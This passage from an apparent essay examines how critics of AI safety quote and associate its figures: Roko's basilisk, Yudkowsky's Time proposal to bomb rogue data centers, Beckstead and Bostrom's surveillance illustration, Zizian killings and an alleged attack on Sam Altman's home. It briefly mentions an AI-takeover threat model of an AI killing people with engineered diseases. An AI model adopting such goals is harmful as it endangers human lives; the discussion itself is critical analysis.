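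The survey supports Burneko if "popular" means well known, since nearly three-quarters of the respondents knew the thought experiment, but only about one in twenty believed it. He doesn't say whether he means well known or widely believed, and a reader who has never heard of the basilisk will probably assume the second.

Burneko mainly objects to treating powerful AI as inevitable. He writes that people in the AI industry who warn of extinction mostly don't ask anyone to stop. They want the public to accept that powerful AI is coming and to discuss only how to build it. Burneko sees the same trick in the basilisk, under which people should obey an imagined future now as if it were settled. In his view, this abandons the idea that humans could decide together not to allow such a technology.

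This is a good criticism of anyone who keeps building dangerous AI on the grounds that somebody will build it anyway. Hubinger still works at Anthropic, so it's reasonable to ask him why. He probably thinks a careful company is better than a careless one, and readers can dispute that without supposing he fears punishment by a future machine. Burneko offers no evidence that either man has ever taken the basilisk seriously.

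The basilisk doesn't explain the warnings, because someone who believed in it would have reason to help build the AI, and the warnings are about why people shouldn't. In Burneko's version, the AI punishes those who tried to prevent it, so a believer would keep quiet and go on working. Coxon instead quit and told the world that the work might kill everyone. A believer would expect severe punishment for that, and even worse for trying to shut AI development down, as Yudkowsky wants to do.

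Burneko wasn't the first to make this connection. Document Journal's *The existential paranoia fueling Elon Musk’s fear of AI* (2018) said that the basilisk had become a joke even to the young men it was mocking, but still presented Musk's fear of AI as a version of "the same wager". Musk had said that a superintelligent AI that kept improving itself would have "a very bad effect", which is a reason for caution and doesn't involve a wager.

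Carl Brown, who runs Internet of Bugs, uses the basilisk against *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. West Coast Stat Views' *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference* (2026), a blog post that quotes him with approval, calls the people who fear the basilisk "True Believers". Brown is more careful. He grants that some doomers reject every version of the basilisk, but thinks the story still shows how much power rationalists expect a superhuman AI to have.

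This criticism has some merit. An AI that can reconstruct the dead from scraps of data is close to a god, and people who discuss one seriously may have lost their sense of what is physically possible. But Yudkowsky and Soares's argument doesn't depend on an AI that can do this. In their story, the AI kills people with engineered diseases, which takes much less power.

The most careful version of the charge comes from RationalWiki, which says that Yudkowsky and LessWrong reject the basilisk but accept almost all of its premises. If premises lead to an absurd conclusion, at least one of them is wrong, so this is a fair challenge to Yudkowsky's decision theory and to his design for a good AI. Roko meant the basilisk as such a challenge. But the argument that AI is dangerous doesn't use those premises. Someone can think that a copy of you isn't you, that there are no parallel universes and that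 timeless decision theory is a mistake, and still worry that a very capable AI with the wrong goals would be hard to stop.

### What the ban does show

Even defenders of LessWrong think that Yudkowsky handled the post badly. Bensinger argues that the ban made no sense whether or not the idea was dangerous. If someone might have repaired the argument, Yudkowsky shouldn't have drawn attention to it by shouting at Roko in public. If nobody could, there was no reason to keep the ban. LessWrong's wiki quotes a later paper on information hazards, which says that often "the best response is no response".

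The ban also hurt the people it was supposed to protect. The deleted discussions were full of arguments against the basilisk, so frightened readers could find the threat elsewhere but had trouble finding the rebuttals. In the 2016 survey, 314 people had read Roko's argument on RationalWiki, almost as many as the 323 who had read his original post.

The secrecy is more serious than the bad temper. For years Yudkowsky told people that a topic was too risky to discuss but wouldn't fully explain why. Even in 2014, when he gave some of his objections to the basilisk, he said he was withholding others in case the reasoning he had just given was flawed. By a rule he had set out two years before Roko's post, people should distrust a source that can support its claims only by its own authority. AI researchers sometimes have good reason to keep things secret, such as instructions for making a virus.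 But someone who asks for that kind of trust should be able to show an outsider what the danger is, and Yudkowsky couldn't, because in this case there was none. One bad decision on an internet forum is weak evidence about how he or anyone else would handle a real secret, though it's fair to ask what they have learned from it.

Critics can also reasonably say that people on the forum were drawn to dangerous ideas. Many enjoyed following a clever argument wherever it led, and this one left a few of them anxious for months. Yudkowsky complained about the same thing in his angry reply, writing that people were clever enough to think of a dangerous idea but not to keep quiet about it, because they cared more about sounding intelligent to their friends.

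## Quoting the most extreme statements

Critics who quote Yudkowsky on policy have better material than the basilisk, because he did write that governments should be willing to bomb a data center. But even an accurate quotation can mislead. For example, a doctor might say, "If the infection spreads and the antibiotics fail, we may have to amputate." A hostile reporter could pick that line from an hour's conversation, cut the two conditions, change "may have to" to "want to", and attribute the view to the whole profession, leaving readers with the false belief that doctors want to amputate.

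Philosophers have names for these moves. Robert Talisse and Scott Aikin argued in *Two Forms of the Straw Man* (2006) that a critic can argue unfairly by choosing a weak opponent as well as by misrepresenting a strong one. Aikin and Casey distinguished three forms in *Straw Men, Weak Men, and Hollow Men* (2011). A straw man is a distorted version of what an opponent said, like the reporter's "want to". A weak man is an accurately reported statement that is among the worst on the other side, which the critic treats as if refuting it settled the matter. A hollow man is a silly view that the critic makes up and attributes to "some people", so that nobody in particular can deny holding it.

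Aikin and John Casey give an example of the weak man in *Don't Feed The Trolls* (2014). A supporter of locally grown food offers several separate reasons for it, and a critic refutes the one about saving fuel and calls the whole movement ridiculous. They think it can be reasonable to clear away a bad argument before turning to better ones, but it is a fallacy to use the bad argument to end the discussion and make opponents look unworthy of a hearing. They also describe the reverse mistake, the "iron man", in which a defender improves a bad statement and then accuses its critics of misreading it.

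Aikin and Casey (2017), in *Straw man*, add that people can spot a misrepresentation only if they know what the opponent thinks. Someone who first hears of AI safety through a quotation about bombing has nothing to compare the quotation with.

### What Yudkowsky wrote in Time

Yudkowsky's essay appeared in TIME on 29 March 2023, along with the news of the open letter asking for a six-month pause. He thought a pause would be better than nothing but refused to sign, because the letter asked for too little. He expected that a superhuman AI, built under anything like present conditions, would kill everyone on Earth. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. Governments would cap the computing power anyone could use to train an AI, lower the cap over the years, and track every GPU sold. (GPUs are the chips companies use to train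 AI.)

Two passages became notorious. In one, Yudkowsky tells governments to "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" if a country outside the agreement is building a large cluster of GPUs. In the other, he wants diplomats to state explicitly that preventing extinction by AI is "a priority above preventing a full nuclear exchange". In the same sentence, he says allied nuclear countries should be "willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange" if that is what it takes to reduce the risk from large training runs.

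About two weeks later, Nirit Weiss-Blatt summed up the proposal in Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* as "data centers should be bombed". Her summary leaves out the treaty and the country that defies it. A reader might think Yudkowsky wanted to bomb existing data centers in the United States, which he wanted the government to shut down by law. Weiss-Blatt also quotes the harsher half of the nuclear sentence accurately, but she stops at "full nuclear exchange" and so leaves out the words "some risk".

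Vice's headline, *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*, makes a subtler change. Yudkowsky did say that a nuclear war would be less bad than extinction, and most people would agree, since a nuclear war would probably leave survivors. Vice replaced "extinction" with "developing advanced AI". Yudkowsky treats the two as nearly the same because he predicts that advanced AI would cause extinction, but a reader who doesn't share that prediction will think he prefers a nuclear war to a more capable chatbot. The article quotes the passage at length, but some people will see only the headline.

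Haldar's *AI doomers will doom us* at first stays fairly close to Yudkowsky's text, saying that he advocates air strikes even at the risk of a nuclear exchange. Later it restates this as the argument that "it's better to provoke nuclear war than get to AGI" and attributes it to "AI doomers" in general. The restatement turns accepting a risk of nuclear war into provoking one, and it presents one man's view as a movement's. Yudkowsky invites some of this by writing that "many researchers" share his expectation that everyone will die, but he doesn't say that they support the air strikes.

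Gyges quotes the nuclear passage in full and describes it as "advocating in favor of risking nuclear war to prevent AI research". This is the most accurate of the four summaries, but it is still too broad because Yudkowsky was writing about large training runs, which most AI research doesn't involve.

Yudkowsky replied on 30 and 31 March. He wrote that he had not suggested using nuclear weapons against anyone and still supported the taboo against using them first. The allies would destroy the data center with conventional weapons, and the nuclear risk was that the country they bombed might retaliate. He thought they should announce this well in advance, because countries that don't know what will make their rivals fight can blunder into war, as he believed happened in both world wars.

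He also thought, too confidently, that his meaning was plain to anyone who hadn't been lied to about it. He begins his sentence by ranking AI extinction above nuclear war, and he doesn't say who would launch first, so an honest reader in a hurry could misunderstand it.

Yudkowsky objected to the word "violence" as well. He argued that every law ultimately rests on force and that he had only been frank about what a treaty would involve. He distinguished lawful force, such as an army enforcing a treaty, from unlawful force, such as someone shooting a city councilor. Weiss-Blatt is entitled to call an air strike violent whoever orders it, but the distinction matters because Yudkowsky was not urging individuals to attack AI companies.

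Weiss-Blatt's article also contains something close to a hollow man. It lists seven marks of an "AI doomer", including believing that only he and a few "chosen ones" can stop AI, wanting frightened people's money and refusing to think about trade-offs. Weiss-Blatt attributes all seven to Yudkowsky. In Time magazine, he asked governments to act and didn't ask for money, although his institute accepts donations. On trade-offs, he had already written that enforcing a treaty might mean "sanctions that will starve families, or a shooting war".

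### Why the full text is alarming too

Restoring the missing words doesn't make the proposal mild. Just before the line about air strikes, Yudkowsky tells governments to fear a "shooting conflict between nations" less than a breach of the ban. He concedes that treaties normally bind only the countries that sign them, and that an alliance ready to bomb a country that hasn't signed would be "extraordinary". A defender who says he asked for an ordinary arms treaty is therefore replacing his proposal with one that is easier to defend.

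Yudkowsky cites Israel's 1981 air strike on Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor, as a precedent. Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Vice considers the more likely case of the United States or China bombing a data center in the other's territory, and concludes that this would start a war, "full stop".

Rough arithmetic shows how this disagreement depends on estimates of extinction risk. Suppose that bombing a data center carries a 5% risk of a nuclear war that would kill two billion people. The expected death toll is 100 million. With eight billion people alive, the strike saves more lives than it takes, on average, only if it lowers the chance of human extinction by more than 1.25 percentage points. Yudkowsky thinks extinction is close to certain if someone builds the AI, so for him the strike easily meets that threshold. Someone who puts the extinction risk from that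 data center at one in a thousand would expect it to kill eight million people, and would regard the strike as more than twelve times worse.

The ban is also meant to last indefinitely. If ten countries defied it over the years and each strike carried the same 5% risk, the chance of at least one nuclear war would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Governments would act on intelligence reports, which can be wrong, as American and British reports were about Iraq's weapons in 2003. People can quote Yudkowsky accurately and still find the proposal frightening.

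Haldar attributes the proposal to longtermism, under which a billion deaths today would be insignificant beside 10⁵⁸ possible future minds. The arithmetic above holds without counting any future minds, and Yudkowsky's essay doesn't mention them. He writes about people who are already alive, including his partner's daughter, Nina, who had just lost a tooth.

Haldar's better argument is about enforcement. To be sure nobody was secretly training a forbidden AI, inspectors would have to look inside every large data center, then chip factories, and perhaps anywhere that used a lot of electricity. Haldar doubts that a body with such powers would stop at AI. The falling cap in Yudkowsky's plan makes this worse, because inspectors would have to watch smaller and smaller computers as training became more efficient. This objection is serious, and it doesn't depend on the misquotation.

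Yudkowsky still supports the policy. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Soares propose that the major powers gather the most advanced AI chips in places where inspectors can monitor them, and suggest making it illegal to own more than eight of the best chips of 2024 without supervision. They explain more clearly than the *Time* essay what would happen if a country refused. The other powers would first ask it to stop and explain that they fear for their own lives. If it carried on, they would destroy its data center by cyberattack, sabotage or conventional air strike, even if it threatened to reply with nuclear weapons. This sequence is more reassuring than the 2023 version, but it still ends with an attack on the data center.

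Researchers at Yudkowsky's institute have since worked on the details of a ban. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose halting dangerous advances while letting people keep using current, safe AI. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) includes a scenario called "Off Switch and Halt", in which governments build the ability to stop AI development before using it. Critics can learn more about what a ban would involve from these documents than from two sentences in a magazine.

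Yudkowsky isn't the only one to raise the idea of attacking data centers, either. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect rival states to sabotage any country that tries to dominate the world through AI, by methods ranging from hacking to possible strikes on data centers. Eric Schmidt used to run Google and Alexandr Wang founded the AI data company Scale AI, so they are not typical doomers. The paper describes a standoff between rivals, though, and doesn't propose a worldwide shutdown.

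Other people who worry about AI publicly objected to the Time essay. When someone posted it on the EA Forum under its original title, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, one user was alarmed that such a prominent member of the community wanted governments to commit to pre-emptive strikes, even against nuclear powers. The user saw this as a reason to reject "naive utilitarianism", in which people talk themselves into wild actions because the stakes seem so high. Another user there thought Israel had been right to bomb Osirak but called Yudkowsky's plan "an unprecedented sanctioning of force". This user pointed out that the world had limited the spread of nuclear weapons without a treaty to bomb anyone suspected of having a reactor.

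### Beckstead on rich and poor countries

Critics quote a passage by Nick Beckstead almost as often, and they also blame Beckstead for ignoring warnings about Bankman-Fried. In *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, a doctoral dissertation in philosophy, Beckstead (2013) argues that shaping the far future matters most. If so, the value of saving a life depends partly on how that life affects later generations. Beckstead suggests that saving lives in poor countries may have smaller "ripple effects" than saving lives in rich ones, because rich countries innovate more and their workers produce more.

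He notes that by "ordinary enlightened humanitarian standards", saving a life in a rich country is about as important as saving one in a poor country. But he writes that it "now seems more plausible" to him that saving a life in a rich country is substantially more important, "other things being equal".

So Beckstead asserts the idea, tentatively and with a qualification. The qualification matters because other things, such as the cost of saving a life, are very unequal. Suppose it costs $5,000 to save a life in a poor country and $1 million in a rich one. A donor with $1 million could then save 200 people in the poor country or one in the rich country, and should prefer the rich country only if a life there is more than 200 times as important. A critic who drops the last four words makes Beckstead seem to recommend taking malaria nets away from African children to pay for American hospitals.

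Keeping those words doesn't answer the objection. By the same reasoning, a rescuer should save an engineer before a cleaner, and a young worker before a pensioner. Many people think it is wrong to rank lives by how productive they are, even as a tiebreaker. Torres has cited the passage as a sign of white supremacy in longtermism. Beckstead's reasons are about innovation and output, not race, but it is fair to point out that a rule favoring rich countries would in practice often favor white people.

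Effective altruists have also found the passage troubling. A post on their forum, *Valuing lives instrumentally leads to uncomfortable conclusions*, quotes it as an especially disturbing example of what happens when people value lives for their side effects.

Beckstead had more influence than most graduate students. *Nick Beckstead on the Importance of the Far Future* (Muehlhauser, 2013) introduces him as a trustee of the Centre for Effective Altruism and a research fellow at Bostrom's institute, and he later ran the FTX Future Fund, so it is reasonable to ask whether he acted on the idea. The movement as a whole evidently didn't, since its malaria charities work in poor countries. Critics have a stronger complaint about the money that longtermists have moved from global health to AI. That shift follows from the dissertation's main thesis, and critics can argue about it without bringing up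 the ripple effects.

### Bostrom on watching everyone

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. As an example, Bostrom imagines that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Even if only one person in a million wanted to destroy a city and didn't fear punishment, there would be thousands of them. The hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball, and that civilization will very probably be devastated if it keeps inventing things without much stronger policing and global government.

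Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what such policing could look like. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that send everything to the cloud. Software looks for suspicious activity and alerts a "freedom officer", who can question the wearer or send a drone. Bostrom says in a note that the Orwellian name is intentional.

After Bostrom presented the idea at a TED conference, Futurism referred to the surveillance "Bostrom is proposing", and Cherwell, Oxford's student newspaper, reported that he had suggested implementing it. Cherwell also said the software would look for signs of a dangerous "idea". In Bostrom's paper, the software monitors people's actions, such as their hand movements, and the objects near them to catch someone preparing an act of mass destruction. Both publications did quote Bostrom's remark that mass surveillance has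 "huge downsides".

In the paper he calls the hypothesis an open question and offers "no judgment about the overall balance" of arguments for and against surveillance. He warns that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and leave people with unpopular beliefs nowhere to hide. He uses the necklace as an illustration, and it is wrong to call it his policy.

Bostrom asserts that surveillance and global government would protect civilization against many possible black balls, and that this is a reason to strengthen both, though other reasons may outweigh it. He thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false. He also argues that governments might need to build the system before they see the danger, because they could have only hours or days to switch it on. He admits that this would amount to "turnkey totalitarianism" but thinks the risk might be worth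 accepting. Critics can find plenty to attack in these passages even when they quote all the qualifications.

In a forum discussion, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis (Nick Bostrom's new paper)*, one early reader anticipated the problem, calling the necklace clearly hypothetical but "destined to be picked up and reported" as a recommendation. The reader suggested that Bostrom reconsider the section before publishing, but he kept it. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, another post on the forum, disputes the argument itself, partly on the grounds that few people want to cause a global catastrophe.

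The necklace is also a poor guide to what AI safety requires. Bostrom's scenario requires watching everyone because his imaginary bomb is made of household materials. The most powerful AI models are trained in enormous data centers, which inspectors can monitor without watching people at home. That would change if people could train a dangerous model on a few computers, and Haldar's worry about inspectors would then apply to private homes.

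### When an extreme quotation is fair

An extreme statement from an important person in a field is news, and a critic can fairly lead with it if it meets four conditions.

A quotation has to include the speaker's own conditions, and so does any summary of it, because far more people will remember the summary. For Yudkowsky, both have to include the treaty, the country that defies it and the words "some risk".

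The speaker should still hold the view. Yudkowsky repeated his view in 2025, so critics can use the present tense. Beckstead's passage is 13 years old, so a critic should at least give the date and look for anything he has written since. If the speaker has repudiated a statement, as Bostrom did with a racist email from 1996, the critic has to mention the repudiation too.

The speaker also needs some influence, because any large forum contains someone who will defend almost anything. All three men clearly have it. Sanders consulted Yudkowsky, Beckstead handed out millions of dollars, and Bostrom's books and papers brought many people into the field.

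Finally, the critic should compare the statement with what others in the field say. Haldar's version fails this test, because the people who signed the 2023 pause letter asked for six months without large training runs, and the idea of air strikes appalled some effective altruists. A fair sentence might be longer than Vice's headline but still alarming: "Yudkowsky, one of the most influential people in AI safety, wants governments to bomb any data center that defies a worldwide ban, even at some risk of nuclear war, and others in the field have condemned the idea."

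Defenders of AI safety should quote their critics by the same rules. Weiss-Blatt ends by comparing doomers to "doomsday cultists", and a defender could easily present that as every critic's view. But responding only to Weiss-Blatt would leave the arguments of more careful critics, such as Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, unanswered.

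## Crimes and misconduct by people near the field

Yudkowsky proposed violence by governments, not by individuals. But prosecutors say that a few people on the edges of the rationalist community have killed people, and that a man who feared human extinction tried to murder Sam Altman. In 2023, women in effective altruist and rationalist circles also told reporters about sexual harassment and abuse. Critics sometimes treat these cases as one, though they differ widely in how much has been proved and in how closely the people involved were connected to AI safety.

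### The Zizians

Outsiders use the name "Zizian" for the circle around Jack LaSota, a blogger known as Ziz. *Rationalist Cults of Silicon Valley* (Leslie, 2025) describes LaSota as a computer science graduate who debated AI safety on LessWrong and moved to the Bay Area to save the world. She never held down a job there, but she became known for wearing a black cape and calling her religion Sith, after the villains of Star Wars. Her followers were highly educated, and many worked in technology or finance. They lived on boats, and later in trucks on land belonging to an elderly landlord, Curtis Lind.

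LaSota became obsessed with the idea that one should never back down from a confrontation. The idea resembles the answer to Roko's basilisk, that nobody has a reason to threaten a person who never gives in. This reasoning works only if the other side can predict what the person will do. Landlords and police officers usually can't, so someone who lives by the rule will get into a lot of fights.

The group came to despise mainstream rationalists and disrupted their events, breaking with them about three years before anyone died. Authorities say that LaSota faked her death to escape charges from a 2019 protest in California. According to *The Zizians and the Rationalist death cults* (Read, 2025), rationalists wrote posts and built websites to warn each other about her. Anna Salamon, a co-founder of the workshop organizer CFAR, told the New York Times that LaSota and her friends had hoped to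 be main characters in the story of AI and found they weren't.

Six people have died in the cases involving the Zizians. WHYY's *A year after border agent's killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges* (2026) gives the fullest account of the California cases. ABC News' *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings* (2026) covers the Pennsylvania case up to June, and Vermont Business Magazine's *Defense seeks court order directing preservation of evidence* (2026) covers the Vermont case up to July.

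| Who died | Who faces charges | Latest reported position |
|---|---|---|
| Emma Borhanian, a Zizian, during a 2022 attack on Lind | Suri Dao and Alexander Leatham, over the attack | Trial repeatedly postponed; Dao's case on hold for competency hearings (February 2026) |
| Rita and Richard Zajko, at home in Pennsylvania, December 2022 | Their daughter Michelle Zajko | Charged with first-degree murder in June 2026; she denies any involvement |
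| Curtis Lind, January 2025 | Maximilian Snyder | In jail awaiting trial (February 2026) |
| Border agent David Maland and Felix Bauckholt, a Zizian, in a Vermont shootout, January 2025 | Teresa Youngblut, over Maland's death | Pleaded not guilty; could face the death penalty; no deadline for pretrial motions (July 2026) |

No court appears to have convicted anyone over any of these deaths, and the case against Zajko has gaps. In ABC News' *Woman charged in 2022 New Year's Eve murder of parents* (2026), the district attorney says that shell casings from her backyard in Vermont match evidence from the scene, and that her phone held a list of mistakes made in the killing. He called her guilt certain "beyond any doubt" but also admitted, "We don't have a smoking gun," and he doesn't know who helped her.

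Authorities describe LaSota as the group's leader, but the charges reported against her concern guns, drugs, trespassing and obstruction, not killing. In November 2026 she was allowed to represent herself in the federal gun case, as Fenton (2026) reported in *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution*. Her lawyers say she rejects the word "Zizian" and denies that she and her friends formed a cult. It is also unclear who counts as a member. By Leslie's account, Snyder had read LaSota's blog but never met her.

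Read's introduction attributes "at least six murders" to the Zizians. But two of the six people killed were Zizians themselves. Lind shot one while others in the group were allegedly attacking him, and a border agent shot the other.

None of the motives reported so far involves AI. The first attack on Lind arose from a rent dispute, and Snyder allegedly killed him to stop him from testifying about the attack. The Vermont deaths followed a traffic stop. Zajko was estranged from her parents, and the district attorney said he couldn't work out what led to their deaths.

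### How the fringe came to describe the center

The Vermont shooting happened hours after Donald Trump's second inauguration, and early coverage focused on immigration. Read recalls the New York Post reporting a "migrant suspect" and popular accounts on X blaming an "illegal immigrant". Youngblut turned out to be an American citizen, and Bauckholt a German with a valid visa. Within days, commentators had settled on rationalism as the explanation instead.

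In April 2025, Courthouse News' *Judge halts case against Zizian murder suspect over competency concerns* (2025) called the Zizians an "anti-AI group". The Associated Press reports that they seem to hold radical views on veganism, animal rights, gender identity and AI. A reporter who mentions only AI turns a local murder case into a story about AI safety, and someone with a different grudge could pick another subject from the list. Bauckholt had worked for the trading firm Jane Street, as Bankman-Fried had, but nobody treats the shootout as a lesson about Wall Street.

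Headlines make this worse. Read writes that rationalism doesn't necessarily lead anyone into violence, but his title refers to "Rationalist death cults" in the plural, although only one group is linked to any deaths. Fenton's headline uses the phrase "Zizian cult leader", while the summary beneath it uses the more cautious "cultlike".

Police may also have taken the word "cult" from the press, which now quotes them for it. When Maryland police arrested LaSota, Zajko and a third person, Daniel Blank, in February 2025, the state trooper in charge had heard from a dispatcher about an Associated Press article on the group, published the day before. He told a local man to look up "Zizians" on Google. He then wrote in his report that the suspects had "ties with the Zizians Cult", and the Associated Press has quoted that report ever since. Readers will take the phrase for the finding of a police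 investigation. Blank's lawyer has argued that a court shouldn't hold him "because of the company in which he was arrested", which is a fair objection even in so small a group.

Gyges, Spiked and Weiss-Blatt have also used the language of cults about much larger groups. If "cult" is to mean more than "strange", it should describe a group that forbids members to contradict its leader, cuts them off from outsiders and makes it hard to leave. Most of AI safety is far from fitting that description. Effective altruists criticize Yudkowsky's forecasts on their own forum, and MacAskill found Yudkowsky's book disappointing. By 2016, most people in the wider community had stopped reading LessWrong regularly.

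LaSota learned to talk about AI and decision theory in the same place as many researchers, so her blog can sound like theirs. This makes it easier to confuse her with them. The shared vocabulary reflects what she had read and doesn't show that the researchers agreed with her. By the time of the killings, they had been warning people about her for years.

### Why there were several such groups

Read and Leslie both more usefully ask why this community has produced more than one group of this kind. Leslie relies on an essay by Ozy Brennan, a writer in the community who knows of about half a dozen such groups, including two that claimed to communicate with demons. One of the groups is Leverage Research, whose intense "debugging" of its employees' minds Leslie likens to Scientology. Another, Black Lotus, took its metaphysics from a role-playing game. Its founder was the man accused of abusing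 two former partners, and CFAR admitted that it had lent him legitimacy.

In Leslie's summary, Brennan begins by saying that some rationalists are anxious and damaged, hope to get rid of their mental flaws, and long to do something heroic, and that the extreme groups attract those who aren't skilled enough to get jobs as AI safety researchers. Salamon's remark about main characters fits this explanation well.

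Rationalists admire people who take ideas seriously, meaning that they act on arguments that convince them. They also value "high agency", or pursuing a goal even when it means breaking convention, and many judge actions only by their consequences. Leslie thinks none of these is wrong in itself, but that they become dangerous when a small, isolated group combines them with a harmful belief.

I find this mostly persuasive, but the principles alone can't be enough to produce a Zizian, because thousands of people hold them and live harmlessly, giving a tenth of their income to malaria charities. The principles may, however, remove a safeguard. Most people who meet a clever argument for something terrible conclude that the argument must be wrong, even if they can't find the mistake. A community that trains its members out of that habit should expect a few of them to come to harm.

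People who think the world may end within ten years can find it easier to believe that their group is the most important one on Earth and that they can set ordinary rules aside for now. They have reason to be careful about how they live with the belief that the world may end, but this has no bearing on whether that belief is true.

### The 2023 reports of harassment and abuse

The Zizians were outcasts, so the misconduct reports are more relevant to how the main community behaves. In February 2023 Charlotte Alter reported in TIME that seven women connected to EA had described misconduct ranging from harassment and coercion to sexual assault. Several said men had used their standing in the movement to draw younger women into polyamorous relationships. A month later Ellen Huet reported in Bloomberg Businessweek on interviews with eight women from the overlapping communities of rationalists,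 effective altruists and AI safety researchers. Some who had complained to the police or the community's own mediators said people had labeled them as trouble and protected the men.

These are accounts given to reporters, not court findings, and the two groups of women may overlap. The Centre for Effective Altruism told TIME that it had already banned some of the accused men from its events and would look into the new allegations. It also said it was hard to tell how much of the problem was specific to EA and how much reflected society in general.

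That last answer is true, since women report harassment in universities and technology companies too, but some of the evidence is about the institution itself. One of the men TIME had described without naming was a trustee of the charity that housed the Centre. He came forward, apologized and resigned. The charity's board then disclosed that the Centre's community liaison had known about the incident since 2021 but had told the board only after the article came out. Even without a survey, this shows that something was wrong with how the trustees were informed about misconduct by one of their own.

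Critics who cite these reports often move straight on to polyamory, as Gyges does. Unusual relationships between consenting adults aren't misconduct, but they become relevant when the people involved also hire, fund or evaluate one another, because a woman who turns a man down may then lose a job or funding, or get an unfair evaluation.

### Violence attributed to fear of AI

AI is in the background of the Zizian cases, but it is the alleged motive for an attack on OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. At about four in the morning on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at his house in San Francisco and set fire to an outside gate. Within an hour or so, police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters. According to the FBI's complaint, described in Gold's *Suspect in attack at Sam Altman's house charged with attempted murder*, he had hit the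 glass doors with a chair and said he wanted "to burn it down and kill anyone inside". Nobody was hurt at the house or the headquarters.

Federal prosecutors allege that the Texas man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at the home of OpenAI's CEO had traveled to California to kill the head of an AI company, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026). The complaint quotes his writing about "our impending extinction", according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home charged* (2026). Prosecutors say he carried a list of AI executives' names and addresses. California has charged him with two counts of attempted murder, and he pleaded not guilty. His lawyer says he was suffering from acute psychosis and is now getting treatment, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing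 Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). The court had scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August.

If the prosecutors are right, this is the clearest case so far of violence inspired by fear of AI. The U.S. attorney said his office would treat it as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed an attempt to change public policy, according to ABC News (2026). If doctors confirm the psychosis, it would complicate this explanation but not rule out fear of AI as an influence, because people with psychosis often build their delusions from whatever frightens those around them.

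Wired reported that in November 2025 OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to stay indoors after a warning that a man once associated with the protest group Stop AI might want to hurt them. The evidence for other incidents is weaker. Barr (2026) mentions in *Man charged after allegedly throwing Molotov cocktail* that bullets struck Altman's home a few days after the fire, but gives no motive, so a critic who lists the gunfire as a "doomer" attack is guessing why it happened.

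Critics can reasonably ask whether the field's language contributes to violence. Someone who hears that a company is about to kill every child on Earth may conclude that burning down its offices is self-defense. That is a reason to choose words carefully and to say plainly why violence is wrong and would fail, but not to hide the danger if it is real. A doctor who finds an epidemic should report it, even though frightened people have sometimes attacked hospitals.

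### Bad luck or a community problem

As with fraud, a list of the worst cases means little without the rate in a comparable group. Suppose 10,000 people have belonged to the rationalist community for 15 years. At the American rate of about five killings per 100,000 people a year, they would commit seven or eight. Prosecutors attribute four to the Zizians. But well-paid programmers commit few killings, and at a tenth of the American rate we would expect fewer than one. Because all four come from one small circle, they are also weaker evidence about the community than four unconnected killings would be.

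Brennan's half a dozen groups look worse. Among 10,000 people, that is about one group per 1,700, a rate that would give a city of a million about 600. The true gap is surely smaller, because an insider will notice tiny groups that nobody would count in a city. I would still guess that this community produces more of them than most. Settling this would require counting such groups the same way elsewhere, for instance among meditation circles, startup founders or student churches. For harassment, it would require surveying women in AI safety and women in other technical fields with the same questions.

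What leaders knew about misconduct can matter more than how common it was. The community handled the Zizians fairly well, because people there recognized the danger early, said so publicly and called the police. Its record on abuse is worse, since CFAR vouched for a man who faced credible allegations and the Centre's trustees didn't hear about allegations against a fellow trustee. Those were failures even if neither organization was worse than average.

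A legislator should ask about failures like these before giving anyone in this community a formal role in overseeing AI. An evaluator that keeps quiet about misconduct by a well-liked colleague might also keep quiet about a bad test result from a friendly company. The remedy is an outside body that takes complaints and has the power to act on them, and AI safety organizations would need one however dangerous advanced AI turned out to be.

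## Guilt by association and fair criticism of networks

Guilt by association means discrediting a person or claim by pointing to a tie to someone disreputable, without showing that the tie affects the matter in dispute. The argument often involves several ties, such as "A took money from B, B admired C, so A shares C's views."

Inferring people's views from a chain of associations can lead to absurd conclusions. Timnit Gebru used to work for Google, which is reportedly among Anthropic's largest investors (Shultz, 2026, *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*). By that logic, Gebru should agree with Dario Amodei about AI, but she is one of his harshest critics, and she left Google in 2020, before Anthropic existed.

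The links in such a chain are usually of different kinds. A payment isn't admiration, and neither of them is agreement. Even a chain made entirely of agreement can break. Suppose that A's opinions correlate with B's at 0.5, on a scale where 1 means that they always go together and 0 means that they have nothing to do with each other, and that B's correlate with C's at 0.5 too. The correlation between A and C can then be anything in the range

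0.5 × 0.5 ± √((1 − 0.5²)(1 − 0.5²)) = 0.25 ± 0.75,

which runs from −0.5 to 1. So A may tend to disagree with C. If the two links are equally strong, each has to exceed about 0.71 before A and C must lean the same way.

Critics can also choose which chain of connections to follow. Duncan counts two steps between one Bay Area engineer and nearly all the others, so a patient critic can connect almost anyone in the industry to a fraudster. Shultz makes the search easier by writing that Anthropic's newly rich employees include open effective altruists, people "hiding in plain sight" and people who are "at least EA-curious". Employees can't clear themselves of hiding a link to EA by denying it, because someone who was hiding one would deny it too.

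### What a tie has to do

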